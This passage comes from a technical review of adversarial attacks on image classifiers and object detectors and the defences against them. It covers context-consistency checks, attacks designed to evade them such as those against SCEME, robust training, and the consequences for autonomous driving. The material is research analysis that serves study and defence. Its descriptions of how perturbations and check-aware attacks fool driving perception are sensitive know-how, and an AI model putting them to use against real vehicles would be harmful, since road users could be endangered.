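| COCO, ResNet-152 | 13.4 | 28.3 | 13.2 | 12.9 | 11.7 |
| COCO, DenseNet-169 | 24.5 | 27.7 | 15.2 | 22.5 | 5.6 |

GAMA has the lowest score in four of the five rows, but TAP clearly beats it when both train on COCO with VGG19. With COCO and ResNet-152, four of the methods are within two points of each other. When Aich and colleagues trained GAMA with five random seeds, the score of one multi-label classifier varied by almost five points, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one method is better.

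These scores fit the view that perturbations transfer because networks compute similar features. A perturbation trained on a classifier, which has no boxes or region proposals, can still ruin a detector's output. DETR had a lower score than Faster R-CNN in all 25 combinations of method, surrogate and training set, although it is more accurate on clean images. But in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, DETR was the unseen detector least likely to report the attacker's chosen label, so a detector that is easy to disrupt can evidently still be hard to push toward a specific wrong answer.

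GAMA can't steer a detector toward a chosen output, because its loss contains no target label or boxes. Aich and colleagues also checked whether the false labels from multi-label classifiers formed pairs that occur in training images. GAMA had the best combined score for plausible pairs and misclassification. However, they pooled the pairs from the whole test set, so the score doesn't measure what share of images would pass a consistency test.

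### Contrasting one patch with the others

*Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks* (Aich, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents LPD-Attack, which uses the differences between parts of a busy scene rather than CLIP or a co-occurrence matrix. If the patch showing a rider's head has features like those of the bike's tyre, a classifier should classify both less reliably.

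At each of four layers of the surrogate, the attack takes the features at one location in the perturbed image. It compares them with the clean image's features at the same location and at 128 others:

L_patch = −log [ exp(s₀) / ( exp(s₀) + Σᵣ exp(sᵣ) ) ]

Here s₀ is the similarity for the same location, and sᵣ is the similarity for a different location r. Each is a dot product divided by 0.07. Training increases both this loss and the mean squared difference between the clean and perturbed features.

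For example, with three other locations instead of 128, suppose the dot product is initially 0.9 for the same location and 0.2 for each of the others. The loss is then almost zero. If the perturbation changes these values to 0.2 and 0.4, the loss rises to about 4.0, because the patch now resembles the other locations more than its own.

This loss is not defined in terms of objects, and the attack needs no object labels or outlines. Aich and colleagues note that several patches may belong to one object, or one patch to several. They add that a bike's engine looks different from its tyre, so the method should work on a picture of a single bike. Training on single-object pictures would show whether the method benefits from several objects or just from varied detail.

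The surrogates were again VGG19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, trained on VOC or COCO, and the perturbation budget was 10. LPD-Attack and its best competitor were nearly equal on multi-label classifiers. With VOC for training and testing, for instance, the surrogates' accuracy was 52.7 per cent under LPD-Attack and 53.7 under TAP, which this paper calls TDA. The gap was much wider on ImageNet. With VOC for training and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the classifiers kept 45.1 per cent accuracy under LPD-Attack, 69.9 under TAP and 73.1 under GAP.

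The wide gap is hard to trust. GAP's 73.1 per cent is almost the clean accuracy, so the attack had barely any effect. In *GAMA*, with the same training images, surrogate, budget and ImageNet classifiers, GAP reduced accuracy to 50.1 per cent and TAP to 43.6. TAP did slightly better there than LPD-Attack did in its own paper. The two papers come from the same group in the same year, and the cause of the difference isn't clear, though it could be the layers or other training settings.

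Aich and colleagues tried one targeted attack, which aimed to have every image labelled "person". With a perturbation budget of 16 and full access to DenseNet-169, LPD-Attack scored 35.0 per cent, CDA 34.9 and GAP 34.6, so the patch loss made almost no difference. All of LPD-Attack's results are for image classifiers.

### Adding the target label as an input

An attacker who wants to choose labels freely needs a multi-target generator, which takes the label as an input.

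Han, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Once a MAN*, call their Multi-target Adversarial Network the first of this kind. One branch extracts features from the image, another encodes the label, and a decoder turns the combination into a perturbed image. The label enters as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the position of its class. Han and colleagues tried appending this list to the features at every location, and using it to make some feature channels stronger and others weaker. The loss adds the size of the perturbation to the cross-entropy:

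L = CE( f(x′), c ) + α ‖x′ − x‖₂

Here x′ is the perturbed image, and α sets how much the size matters.

One network covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes after 280,000 training iterations. Training a separate generator for each class, at 120,000 iterations each, would take 120 million iterations, about 430 times as many. The separate generators would have 7.8 billion weights in total, compared with 8.6 or 10.7 million for the shared network.

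The shared network produced the requested label in over 98 per cent of attempts when it had full access to the classifier. Transfer depended on the architecture. Perturbations generated against VGG16 succeeded in 54 to 67 per cent of attempts on the similar VGG19 but only about 2 per cent on ResNet-152. Han and colleagues limit the root-mean-square change to 10, which allows single pixel values to change by more, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with those for a fixed limit per pixel.

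Yang and colleagues improved transfer considerably with a generator that converts the label into a learned vector and attaches it to the image features. A single generator became less effective as the number of labels grew, so they trained 20 generators with 50 labels each to cover all 1,000. Labels that the classifier represents similarly interfered with each other in training, so they gave each generator a varied set. With a budget of 16 and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average success rate on six unseen classifiers was 29.1 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the best gradient attack tested. At 50 labels per generator, two generators would be enough for COCO's 80 classes.

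*Dual-Flow*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), replaces the usual generator with a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. A pretrained model first moves the photograph a short way towards noise. A second version, fine-tuned through a small set of added weights, then removes the noise while steering the image towards the target label. At each step back, training estimates the final image, clips it to the budget and computes the cross-entropy on the surrogate. The attack takes several steps in each direction, so it is slower than the earlier single-pass generators, but it still needs no gradients from a classifier after training.

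In *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Liu, Peng and colleagues argue that a list of numbers describes a label poorly because it has no spatial structure. In their examples, earlier generators given "barometer" as the target label left out the barometer's pointer and scale. Their 2D tensor-guided method feeds the label's name to Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, and uses the resulting 64-by-64 grid of features to guide the perturbation. During training, it also masks random parts of the perturbation so that the remaining parts have to contain complete features of the target. They report higher success rates on ImageNet classifiers than earlier methods.

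### Sharing one generator between labels

A shared generator saves training time, but it may transfer less well because it has to learn several tasks. *Dual-Flow* gives a useful comparison, with eight target labels, a budget of 16 and Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The table shows average success on six unseen ImageNet classifiers:

| Method | One generator for all eight labels | One generator per label |
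|---|---|---|
| CD-AP | – | 45.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 51.1% | – |
| CGNC | 52.8% | 70.0% |
| Dual-Flow | 74.0% | 76.8% |

CGNC, which describes the label with a CLIP embedding, loses 17 points when the labels share a generator, while Dual-Flow loses 3. The shared Dual-Flow model also transfers better than eight separate CGNC generators. Its success rate on the surrogate itself is 90.1 per cent, compared with 96.0 for shared CGNC, so it may fit the peculiarities of that network less closely.

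Yang and colleagues' shared generator beats eight separate CD-AP generators by 6 points. Sharing may not explain the gain, because the two methods also limit and smooth the perturbation differently.

Sharing one generator across labels can improve transfer between models when there are few labels. Han and colleagues trained single-label and shared generators for the same number of iterations on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten classes. When attacks made on ResNet-32 were transferred to VGG16, the success rate was 58.7 per cent with separate generators and 67.7 per cent with a shared one. They suggest that competition between labels makes the generator learn more general features, and say the result proves it, but they didn't examine the features, so the result is only consistent with that idea.

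In Yang and colleagues' tests on face recognition, the attacker tried to make one person's photograph match another's. When the number of target identities rose from one to five, the generator's average success rate on four unseen networks fell from 64.3 to 57.9 per cent. The additional identities were probably harder to imitate, since the success rate of a gradient attack, which handles each identity separately, fell by almost as much, from 32.9 to 27.2 per cent.

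Sharing one network among eight labels replaces eight training runs with one. With 1,000 labels, it replaces 1,000 runs, but each label gets much less training. At Han and colleagues' batch size of 32, the shared network processed about 9,000 images per label, compared with 3.8 million for a generator trained on one label. The 3-point loss for Dual-Flow's eight labels may therefore be a poor predictor of the loss for a generator covering hundreds.

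### From one label to a whole scene

The success rates given here for multi-target generators were all measured on image classifiers or face-recognition networks, so they do not show how often such a generator could make a detector output a chosen label. Yang and colleagues used COCO only as a source of training photographs.

Attacking a detector also requires a full attack plan, not just a target label. If the attacker wants a stop sign to be detected as a clock, spreading clock features over the whole picture might instead produce several false clocks in the background and leave the sign's label unchanged.

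With 80 classes, an attack plan for five objects can assign labels in 80⁵, or about 3.3 billion, ways, before any choice of boxes. No attacker could train a separate generator for each, so a generator for whole scenes would need to take the plan as input, with a label for each location. Liu and colleagues' grid has the right shape for this, but it contains the appearance of a single class rather than a layout. The loss would also have to measure how far the detector's output is from a full list of target detections, as TOG's does. Training would then have to balance the conflicting perturbations that neighbouring objects require, in addition to the competition between labels that already weakens a shared generator.

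## Context checks and robust training as defences

A defender can look for signs of an attack in a detector's output, or train the detector so that attacks do less damage. The first approach includes context checks, which test whether the detections in a scene belong together. The co-occurrence test of Cai and colleagues can only pass or fail a list of labels. More elaborate checks score how well a detection fits its scene and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

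A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. Researchers often summarise this trade-off by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, a check with a high AUC may still catch few attacks when false alarms have to be rare.

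### SCEME's context profiles

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a check called SCEME on top of Faster R-CNN. The detector's second stage describes each proposed region by a vector of features, r. SCEME links every region to all the others and to a node for the whole scene, then updates each region's features with information from these neighbours. Two small recurrent networks do this, one for the other regions and one for the scene. Each has an update gate and a reset gate, which control how much of the region's original information to keep and how to combine it with the new information. The gate values therefore record how the surroundings affected the region. Together with the original features, they form the region's context profile:

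x = [r, γᵤ₁, γᵤ₂, γᵣ₁, γᵣ₂]

For each class, SCEME has an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An auto-encoder trained on the profiles of clocks should reconstruct a clock's profile well and a stop sign's profile badly. If an attack makes the detector label a stop sign as a clock, SCEME passes the sign's profile to the clock auto-encoder and flags the region if the reconstruction error is too high. A separate auto-encoder covers regions that the detector labels as background.

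Li and colleagues attacked one object or background region per image and changed only the pixels inside its box. They compared SCEME with feature squeezing, which ignores context and instead tests whether a prediction changes when the image is smoothed and its colours are simplified. They also tried a simpler model based on co-occurrence statistics, which can't be applied to hiding or appearing attacks because it has no statistics for background. The AUC for individual regions was:

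| Check | VOC: relabelling | VOC: hiding | VOC: appearing | COCO: relabelling | COCO: hiding | COCO: appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.724 | 0.620 | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.682 | 0.578 |
| Co-occurrence model | 0.675 | – | – | 0.605 | – | – |
| SCEME, region features only | 0.866 | 0.976 | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.976 | 0.810 |
| SCEME, full context profile | 0.938 | 0.981 | 0.869 | 0.959 | 0.984 | 0.886 |

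The COCO results cover only 11 of the 80 object classes, because the others had too few examples to train an auto-encoder.

Most of SCEME's success comes from the region's own features. Adding the gates raises the AUC for relabelling by 0.06 to 0.07 and for hiding by less than 0.01. These gains may understate the role of context, since the region's features already contain information from a wide receptive field.

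Relations between objects also seem to matter less to SCEME than its design suggests. On VOC, the AUC for relabelling was 0.927 in images with one object, about 0.89 with three to five, and 0.912 with six. If SCEME relied mainly on other objects, single-object images should have had the lowest AUC. The AUC depended more clearly on the number of proposals around the attacked object, rising from 0.830 with one to three proposals to 0.950 with nine to twelve. Overlapping regions on one object should have the same label, so SCEME may work partly by detecting that an attack has changed some of them more than others.

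In a separate test on 1,000 perturbed stop signs, Li and colleagues measured how many SCEME caught at a fixed false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate per region | Feature squeezing | SCEME, region features only | SCEME, full profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 33% | 54% |
| 1% | 0% | 64% | 74% |
| 10% | 8% | 91% | 93% |

Context helps most when false alarms have to be rare. But these false-alarm rates are per region, and a clean image contains many regions. If an image has 40 regions and errors are independent, a rate of 0.1 per cent would cause a false alarm in 4 per cent of clean images, and a rate of 1 per cent would do so in 33 per cent. Errors within an image are probably correlated, which would lower these figures.

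SCEME also has practical drawbacks. It needs the detector's internal features, has to process hundreds of proposals per image, and must be retrained whenever the detector changes.

### A language model for lists of objects

The check in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* avoids these drawbacks by using only the detector's final output. It divides the image into a grid of nine cells and turns each detection into a "word" that combines a class with a cell, such as "dog, cell 5". The words for one image form a sentence. VOC's 20 classes give 180 possible words, and COCO's 80 give 720.

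A language model based on RoBERTa learns from the labels of the training images by predicting words that have been masked. To check a new image, the program masks each word in turn and finds the probability that the model gives to it, based on the rest of the sentence. The lowest of these probabilities is the image's consistency score:

score = minᵢ P(wordᵢ | all other words)

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.01 to the three words in a sentence, the score is the lowest of these, 0.01. One implausible object is therefore enough to trigger an alarm.

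The same language model can check the output of Faster R-CNN and YOLO without retraining. The tests used attacks with a perturbation budget of 10 on images with at least two objects, and gave these AUCs for whole images:

| Detector and dataset | Relabelling | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| YOLO, VOC | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
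| YOLO, COCO | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

On Faster R-CNN and VOC, a version of SCEME adapted to score whole images reached 0.93 for relabelling attacks, 0.95 for hiding attacks and 0.87 for appearing attacks. The language model has much less information, but it comes close to SCEME's score on relabelling and matches it on appearing. The paper doesn't report detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge how often the check would interrupt a working system.

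The context check can miss an attack when the false labels form a plausible scene. In one missed attack, the detector labelled a person as a horse, and the resulting list of a person and a horse was ordinary. In another, it labelled a keyboard as a second laptop. The check also raised a false alarm on a genuine photograph of a boat near a cow. More varied training data might prevent some of these false alarms, but it would also lead the check to accept more false scenes.

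*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* acknowledges that the check can't detect an attack that is consistent with the scene's context. It argues that such attacks are harder to construct and likely to do less harm, as when a bus is labelled as a car. The example of a person labelled as a horse gives weaker support to the claim about harm.

### Why hiding breaks context less than relabelling

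An invented street scene with a person, a bicycle and a car shows why the language model has trouble with hidden objects. The table gives the probability of each word when the program masks it:

| Object | Clean image | Bicycle relabelled as boat | Bicycle hidden | Person hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 | – |
| Bicycle | 0.20 | 0.001 (as boat) | – | 0.04 |
| Car | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
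| Score | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Relabelling the bicycle adds a word that is very unlikely given the rest of the scene, so the score drops to 0.001. Hiding the bicycle removes the least expected word, so the attacked image gets a better score than the clean one.

Hiding an object lowers the score only if that object made another one more likely. In the example, the bicycle is less likely without a person nearby, and the score falls from 0.20 to 0.04. A busy scene often has other objects that provide the same context. If the street contained five people, hiding one would hardly affect the bicycle's probability. This probably explains why the AUC for hiding is close to chance on COCO, which has many more objects per image than VOC.

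The higher AUC on VOC may also reflect the choice of images. The tests excluded clean images with a single object, but hiding one of two objects leaves a list with only one word. The model may then give that word a low probability simply because it has no context for it.

SCEME detects hidden objects much better because it still examines a region after the detector has labelled it as background. A hidden dog still has features that the background auto-encoder can't reconstruct well. The region's features alone give an AUC of 0.976 for hiding attacks on both datasets, so the relations between objects contribute little to this result.

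### Attacks designed with the check in mind

These tests used attacks that were not designed to avoid the checks. Yin and colleagues then designed attacks on SCEME to fool the detector while keeping the context profiles looking normal. They set SCEME's threshold so that it raised a false alarm on 10 per cent of clean images. The unflagged share in the table covers only attacks that fooled the detector.

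| Dataset and goal | Fooled the detector: plain attack | Fooled the detector: check-aware attack | Unflagged: plain attack | Unflagged: check-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, relabelling | 97.0% | 88.6% | 19.9% | 90.5% |
| VOC, hiding | 98.6% | 98.6% | 30.1% | 87.2% |
| VOC, appearing | 90.5% | 68.2% | 43.6% | 96.4% |
| COCO, relabelling | 93.1% | 86.9% | 11.9% | 83.7% |
| COCO, hiding | 97.3% | 90.8% | 11.2% | 75.5% |
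| COCO, appearing | 78.1% | 66.4% | 19.4% | 86.1% |

At this threshold, SCEME flags 10 per cent of clean images. It flags successful check-aware relabelling attacks on VOC about as often, so an alarm is almost no evidence of an attack. It flags appearing attacks even less often. On COCO, the check is still slightly useful, since it flags 24 per cent of successful hiding attacks.

Evading the check makes it harder to fool the detector, especially in appearing attacks, but the share of attempts that do both still rises sharply. For relabelling on VOC, it increases from 19 to 80 per cent.

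Some of these attacks produced helper objects without an explicit plan for them. When the attack changed a car's label to TV monitor, the detector also reported a table in the parking lot. When another car's label changed to bicycle, the detector also reported a person on top of it.

Keeping the weights and training data secret gave SCEME almost no protection. An attacker who knew only the design trained a separate detector and check on other VOC images, then used these two models to compute the perturbations. Relabelling fooled the real detector in 88.1 per cent of attempts, and SCEME failed to flag 92.3 per cent of these successes. Transfer was fairly easy here because both systems had the same design and similar training data. Cai and colleagues found that perturbations lost much more of their effect when moved between detectors of different designs.

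Attacks that could change only the pixels in the victim's region were less successful. On VOC, the share that fooled the detector fell from 88.6 to 66.7 per cent for relabelling, from 98.6 to 88.6 for hiding, and from 68.2 to 34.5 for appearing. The share that the context check did not flag hardly changed, staying between 89 and 95 per cent, so the attacks were less successful mainly because they fooled the detector less often. Yin and colleagues suggest that changing a single region is more likely to violate the scene's context, but having fewer pixels to change is a simpler explanation.

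Overall success on COCO also tended to fall as images contained more objects, which is some comfort for a defender.

Each of these attacks had only one victim object, so they don't show how well SCEME would detect an attack that aims for several false labels. Yin and colleagues also didn't test the language-model check. An attack plan copied from a real photograph, as in GLOW, would probably pass that check if the detector output the planned labels, because the language model learned from the same kind of label list.

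### Comparing a detector with a segmentation model

A different kind of check compares two vision models on the same image. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed running an object detector alongside an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object and also gives it a label and a box. Two detections match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap sufficiently, for example with an IoU above 0.5. If M is the number of matches, and the two models report N₁ and N₂ objects, the consistency score simplifies to

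C = 2M / (N₁ + N₂)

If the detector reports eight objects, the segmentation model reports six, and five match, the score is 10/14, or 0.71. If a perturbation makes the detector report 40 objects and only three match, the score falls to 6/46, or 0.13, and the check raises an alarm.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images from BDD100K, using untargeted attacks with a budget of 16. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. The models in the best pairs had similar designs and backbones. Although perturbations transfer well between such models, they produce different false objects in each, so the two outputs rarely agree.

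The results may not carry over to an attack on one object. If both models correctly report the same ten objects, the score is 1. Relabelling one object in the detector's output lowers it to 18/20 (0.90), and hiding one lowers it to 18/19 (0.95). In one pair tested, clean images had an average score of 0.91, so a change to a single object could easily be mistaken for ordinary disagreement between the models. A perturbation that gave both models the same false label would not lower the score. Similar backbones might make this more likely, in which case the recommended pairs would be the wrong choice.

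Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the check. For the same pair, attacking the detector alone reduced the average score to 0.10. Attacking both models gave 0.34, and adding a reward for agreement between them gave 0.52. The check still had an AUC of 0.95 against this last attack at the highest weight on agreement they report.

This is a better result than SCEME's, but the attack was an easier test of the defence. It tried to ruin both models' outputs while making their errors similar, which is hard to do. An attacker who wanted one particular false scene could use the same attack plan against both models and leave most of the true objects in place. The paper doesn't test this, or any other attack with chosen labels for several objects. It also notes that its attack could be improved.

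The check needs a second model, but many driving systems already run one. The pair of models used for timing took up 350 megabytes and processed 20 images per second, while RobustDet, a modified detector trained to resist attacks, took up 643 megabytes and processed 11 per second. Chen and colleagues also report a detection rate of 99.9 per cent for their check and 19 per cent for RobustDet, but these figures measure different things. RobustDet's figure is the share of attacked images on which its output still agreed well enough with the true objects. The check can raise an alarm when something is wrong, but it does not recover the correct detections.

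A small road test used a printed stop sign with a perturbation designed to fool only the detector. As a vehicle approached from 50 metres away, the detector failed at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found the sign, and the check logged the attack.

### Training on objectness attacks

Robust training is meant to keep detections correct under attack. Saha and colleagues trained a detector to rely less on context, but adversarial training is more common. Choi and Tian adapted it to YOLOv4 after finding that attacks on objectness did the most damage. For each training image, their method computes three single-step perturbations with a budget of 4, one each for the objectness, box position and class parts of the loss. It keeps the perturbation that increases the total loss most and trains the detector on both the clean and the perturbed image.

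They compared this method with training on a single kind of attack. The table gives the mAP under a ten-step objectness attack with a budget of 4:

| Training | KITTI | COCO traffic images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Box-position attacks | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| Class attacks | 39.3 | 31.7 |
| Attacks on the total loss | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| Objectness attacks | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Strongest of the three | 42.3 | 34.8 |

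On KITTI, training on objectness attacks alone was clearly best, beating the more complicated method by 7 points. This advantage nearly disappeared on COCO, where all five kinds of adversarial training scored within about 3 points of each other. Training on almost any perturbation therefore helps somewhat, even if the perturbation itself does little damage.

The best scores under attack on KITTI and the COCO images are still about 31 points below the standard detector's clean scores of 80.1 and 66.1. Choi and Tian give clean scores only for the standard detector, so it is unknown how much their training reduces accuracy on clean images. The method also has to compute three perturbations for every training image, but it uses a single step for each, which takes less computation than a full PGD attack.

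The attacks in these tests affected the whole image and had no target labels. A detector that keeps more of its mAP under them may also resist an attack that relabels several chosen objects, but the paper provides no direct evidence of this.

### Limiting how far the output can move

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, take another approach, published in July 2026, that doesn't require attacked images for training. They build a version of SSD whose output can change only a limited amount when the image changes. A network g is L-Lipschitz if, for every image x and perturbation δ,

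‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

A network's Lipschitz constant L is the most it can magnify a perturbation. For layers applied one after another, the product of their constants is an upper bound on L. This bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for ten layers that can each double a change, but 1 for ten layers with a constant of 1.

LipSSD keeps most layers at a Lipschitz constant of 1 by making their weight matrices nearly orthogonal, so they hardly stretch or shrink a signal. It also replaces the usual activation function with one that sorts values instead of setting negative ones to zero. The layers that predict box positions remain unconstrained, so there is no formal guarantee that a small perturbation will leave the detections unchanged. A second version, SLipSSD, loosens the limit to improve accuracy on clean images.

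The attacks had full access to each detector, including the constrained ones. The table gives the mAP on clean images and under DAG and the three kinds of TOG attack:

| Dataset and detector | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, standard SSD | 78.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| VOC, SLipSSD | 65.1 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 40.0 | 7.0 |
| VOC, LipSSD | 56.6 | 37.4 | 41.4 | 52.0 | 25.7 |
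| KITTI, standard SSD | 79.8 | 32.7 | 21.1 | 34.8 | 20.9 |
| KITTI, SLipSSD | 80.0 | 76.3 | 66.5 | 76.3 | 67.2 |
| KITTI, LipSSD | 76.8 | 75.9 | 74.0 | 76.4 | 73.6 |

On VOC, LipSSD loses 22 points of clean accuracy, a serious drawback for most uses. On KITTI, it loses almost no accuracy on clean images and little more under attack, but KITTI has only three classes, and the attacks on it were much weaker.

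The perturbation budget here is an L2 norm of 3 on VOC and 1 on KITTI, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A VOC image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values, so spreading the budget evenly would change each by about 1.5 on the 0–255 scale. For KITTI's images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the change would be about 0.14. Changing every value by 10 on the same scale, as many contextual attacks may do, would need a budget of about 20 on VOC and 70 on KITTI.

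An L2 attack can concentrate its changes on the most sensitive pixels, so the two kinds of budget aren't directly comparable. Still, the KITTI scores are little evidence of robustness to the larger perturbations used in contextual attacks. When Lébé and colleagues raised the KITTI budget to 3, LipSSD kept an mAP of 64.9 under the vanishing attack and 46.3 under fabrication, while the standard SSD fell to 1.6 and 5.7.

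They also combined the looser SLipSSD with an adversarial training method that uses attacks on class and box position. On VOC with a budget of 5, this gave the following scores:

| Detector with adversarial training | Clean | Class attack | Position attack | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SSD | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 38.4 | 15.1 |
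| SLipSSD | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 36.2 | 53.7 | 20.3 |

The standard SSD did slightly better against the two attacks used in training, and SLipSSD did better against the other four. This supports the claim that limiting sensitivity helps against unfamiliar attacks, although the advertised gain of "up to 15 points" applies only to mislabelling. The other three gains are between 1.6 and 5.2 points. Adversarial training also lowered the standard SSD's clean score from 78.7 to 64.1, which gives some idea of the loss in clean performance that Choi and Tian leave out.

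Training LipSSD takes about twice as long as training a standard SSD, and its constraints mean it can't start from ordinary pretrained weights. Once trained, the detector runs at normal speed. DAG and the mislabelling attack try to change many objects at once, so these tests go further than SCEME's in that respect. None of the tests uses an attack plan whose labels fit together, and mAP doesn't measure how often the detector reported the labels the attacker wanted.

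On FCOS, another convolutional detector, the method raised the KITTI score under the vanishing attack from 57.5 to 74.0 but lowered the clean score from 78.7 to 74.7. Lébé and colleagues left out detection transformers because limiting the Lipschitz constant of self-attention is still unsolved.

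## What the attacks mean for driving systems

Researchers have tested most of these attacks and defences on individual photographs, evaluating only the detector's output. In a vehicle, a tracker links detections across video frames, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) may cover the same objects, and a planner turns the result into steering and braking. Any of these stages can correct a detector's error or pass it on.

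Suppose a tracker accepts a new object after three consecutive detections and drops a known one after five consecutive misses. A false pedestrian in a single frame then has no effect, and a car that the detector misses for two frames stays on the planner's map.

The type of error also matters. A car labelled as a boat is still an obstacle in the same place, so a planner that avoids every obstacle would steer around it. A stop sign labelled as a clock is more serious, because the vehicle loses its instruction to stop. Ismail (2026) points out in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that even then, the vehicle might brake for cross traffic that it senses separately.

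*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tests three earlier attacks that hide objects from four detectors. The evaluation includes tracking, planning and control, and measures success by outcomes such as collisions. The attacks had limitations that made them weaker by this measure, and the paper proposes a new attack designed around the whole driving system.

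### Detection accuracy and driving safety

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how much a loss of detection accuracy affects driving. They attacked Stereo R-CNN and DSGN, two detectors that estimate objects' 3D positions from a pair of cameras. For each of 600 KITTI driving scenes, they passed the detected boxes to a program that judged which objects were moving, and then to a planner. The planner, which ran in the CommonRoad framework, searched for a path to an area 15 metres away in the same lane or an adjacent one.

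The success rate is the share of scenes in which the planner finds a path, and the collision rate is the share of those paths that hit something. Together they give the main measure:

safe driving rate = success rate × (1 − collision rate)

With Stereo R-CNN and no attack, the planner found a path for a move to the right in 84.9 per cent of scenes. Of those paths, 3.3 per cent led to a collision, so the safe driving rate was 82.1 per cent.

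The whole-image perturbations were very small and had no target labels. A single step that changed pixel values by at most 0.4 lowered DSGN's average precision on the easiest KITTI objects from 70.9 to 22.0. After three steps, it was almost zero. Yet the safe driving rate in the same lane was still 95.8 per cent, exactly as before the attack. The table gives the safe driving rates for this detector and for Stereo R-CNN, with a perturbation of up to 4 and with two ways of placing an adversarial patch:

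| Detector and manoeuvre | Clean | Whole-image perturbation | Patch anywhere in the image | Patch aimed at the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN, left | 87.7% | 86.4% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| DSGN, straight | 95.8% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| DSGN, right | 83.0% | 79.7% | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| Stereo R-CNN, left | 87.0% | 79.2% | 68.9% | 81.9% |
| Stereo R-CNN, straight | 95.3% | 87.4% | 80.1% | 54.7% |
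| Stereo R-CNN, right | 82.1% | 73.0% | 65.9% | 71.2% |

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that perturbations barely affect safety is fair for DSGN's safe driving rate but less so for collisions. With the strongest perturbation, the collision rate for a move to the right rose from 1.7 to 5.9 per cent with DSGN and from 3.3 to 11.3 per cent with Stereo R-CNN. This increase is less visible in the safe driving rate because failed planning accounts for most unsafe scenes even without an attack.

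They attribute the gap between accuracy and safety to perturbations mostly creating false boxes beside the road, where the planner wouldn't drive anyway. Roadsides have more complex texture than asphalt, which may make it easier to produce false objects there. In the scenes they show, the false boxes disappeared when they replaced the roadside texture with road surface.

The accuracy measure is also stricter than a planner needs. KITTI counts a 3D box as correct only if its IoU with the true box is above 0.7. If the box around a 1.6-metre-wide car shifts sideways by 30 centimetres, the IoU falls to 1.3/1.9, or 0.68, and the detection counts as wrong, although a planner would still receive a car in roughly the right place. Zhang and colleagues observed such small shifts, though they consider the roadside boxes more important.

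Zhang and colleagues optimised patches with a radius of at most 38 pixels to make each detector report an object that wasn't there. When the patch was in the vehicle's path, Stereo R-CNN's average precision on easy objects fell only from 56.5 to 47.8, but the safe driving rate in the same lane fell from 95.3 to 54.7 per cent. Most of this drop came from the planner failing to find a path, not from collisions. It found one in only 57.5 per cent of scenes, down from 96.4, because a false object blocked the road. A real vehicle would presumably brake in that situation, which could be dangerous in traffic.

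The same kind of patch had almost no effect on driving with DSGN, although patches placed anywhere lowered DSGN's average precision on easy objects by 7 points, compared with 3 for Stereo R-CNN. Zhang and colleagues credit a DSGN module that pools features over areas of several sizes and seems to stop the patch's influence from spreading. Their evidence is a comparison of feature maps, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

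Some of the patch results are inconsistent. Averaged over the three manoeuvres, Stereo R-CNN had a safe driving rate of 71.6 per cent with patches placed anywhere. The paper then splits these cases into patches that lay in the direction of the manoeuvre (74.4 per cent) and patches that did not (90.1 per cent), but the overall average has to lie between those two figures.

The test also covers very little driving. At the speeds used, 22 to 47 km/h, a vehicle travels 15 metres in about one to two and a half seconds. The planner works from a single moment, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attack lasts for several seconds or when the vehicle's own movement changes the next image. The tables also don't show how safely the planner would drive with an empty list of objects. If most of the paths were clear anyway, the planner would score well without any detections.

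### People, vehicles and road signs

An average over all classes can hide differences between them that matter for driving. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Teli and Oh, 2021) compares five COCO classes: people, cars, trucks, stop signs and traffic lights. For each class, Teli and Oh computed one universal perturbation, with a budget of 10, to hide its objects from a Faster R-CNN detector. They kept only images in which the detector had found at least one object of that class before the attack.

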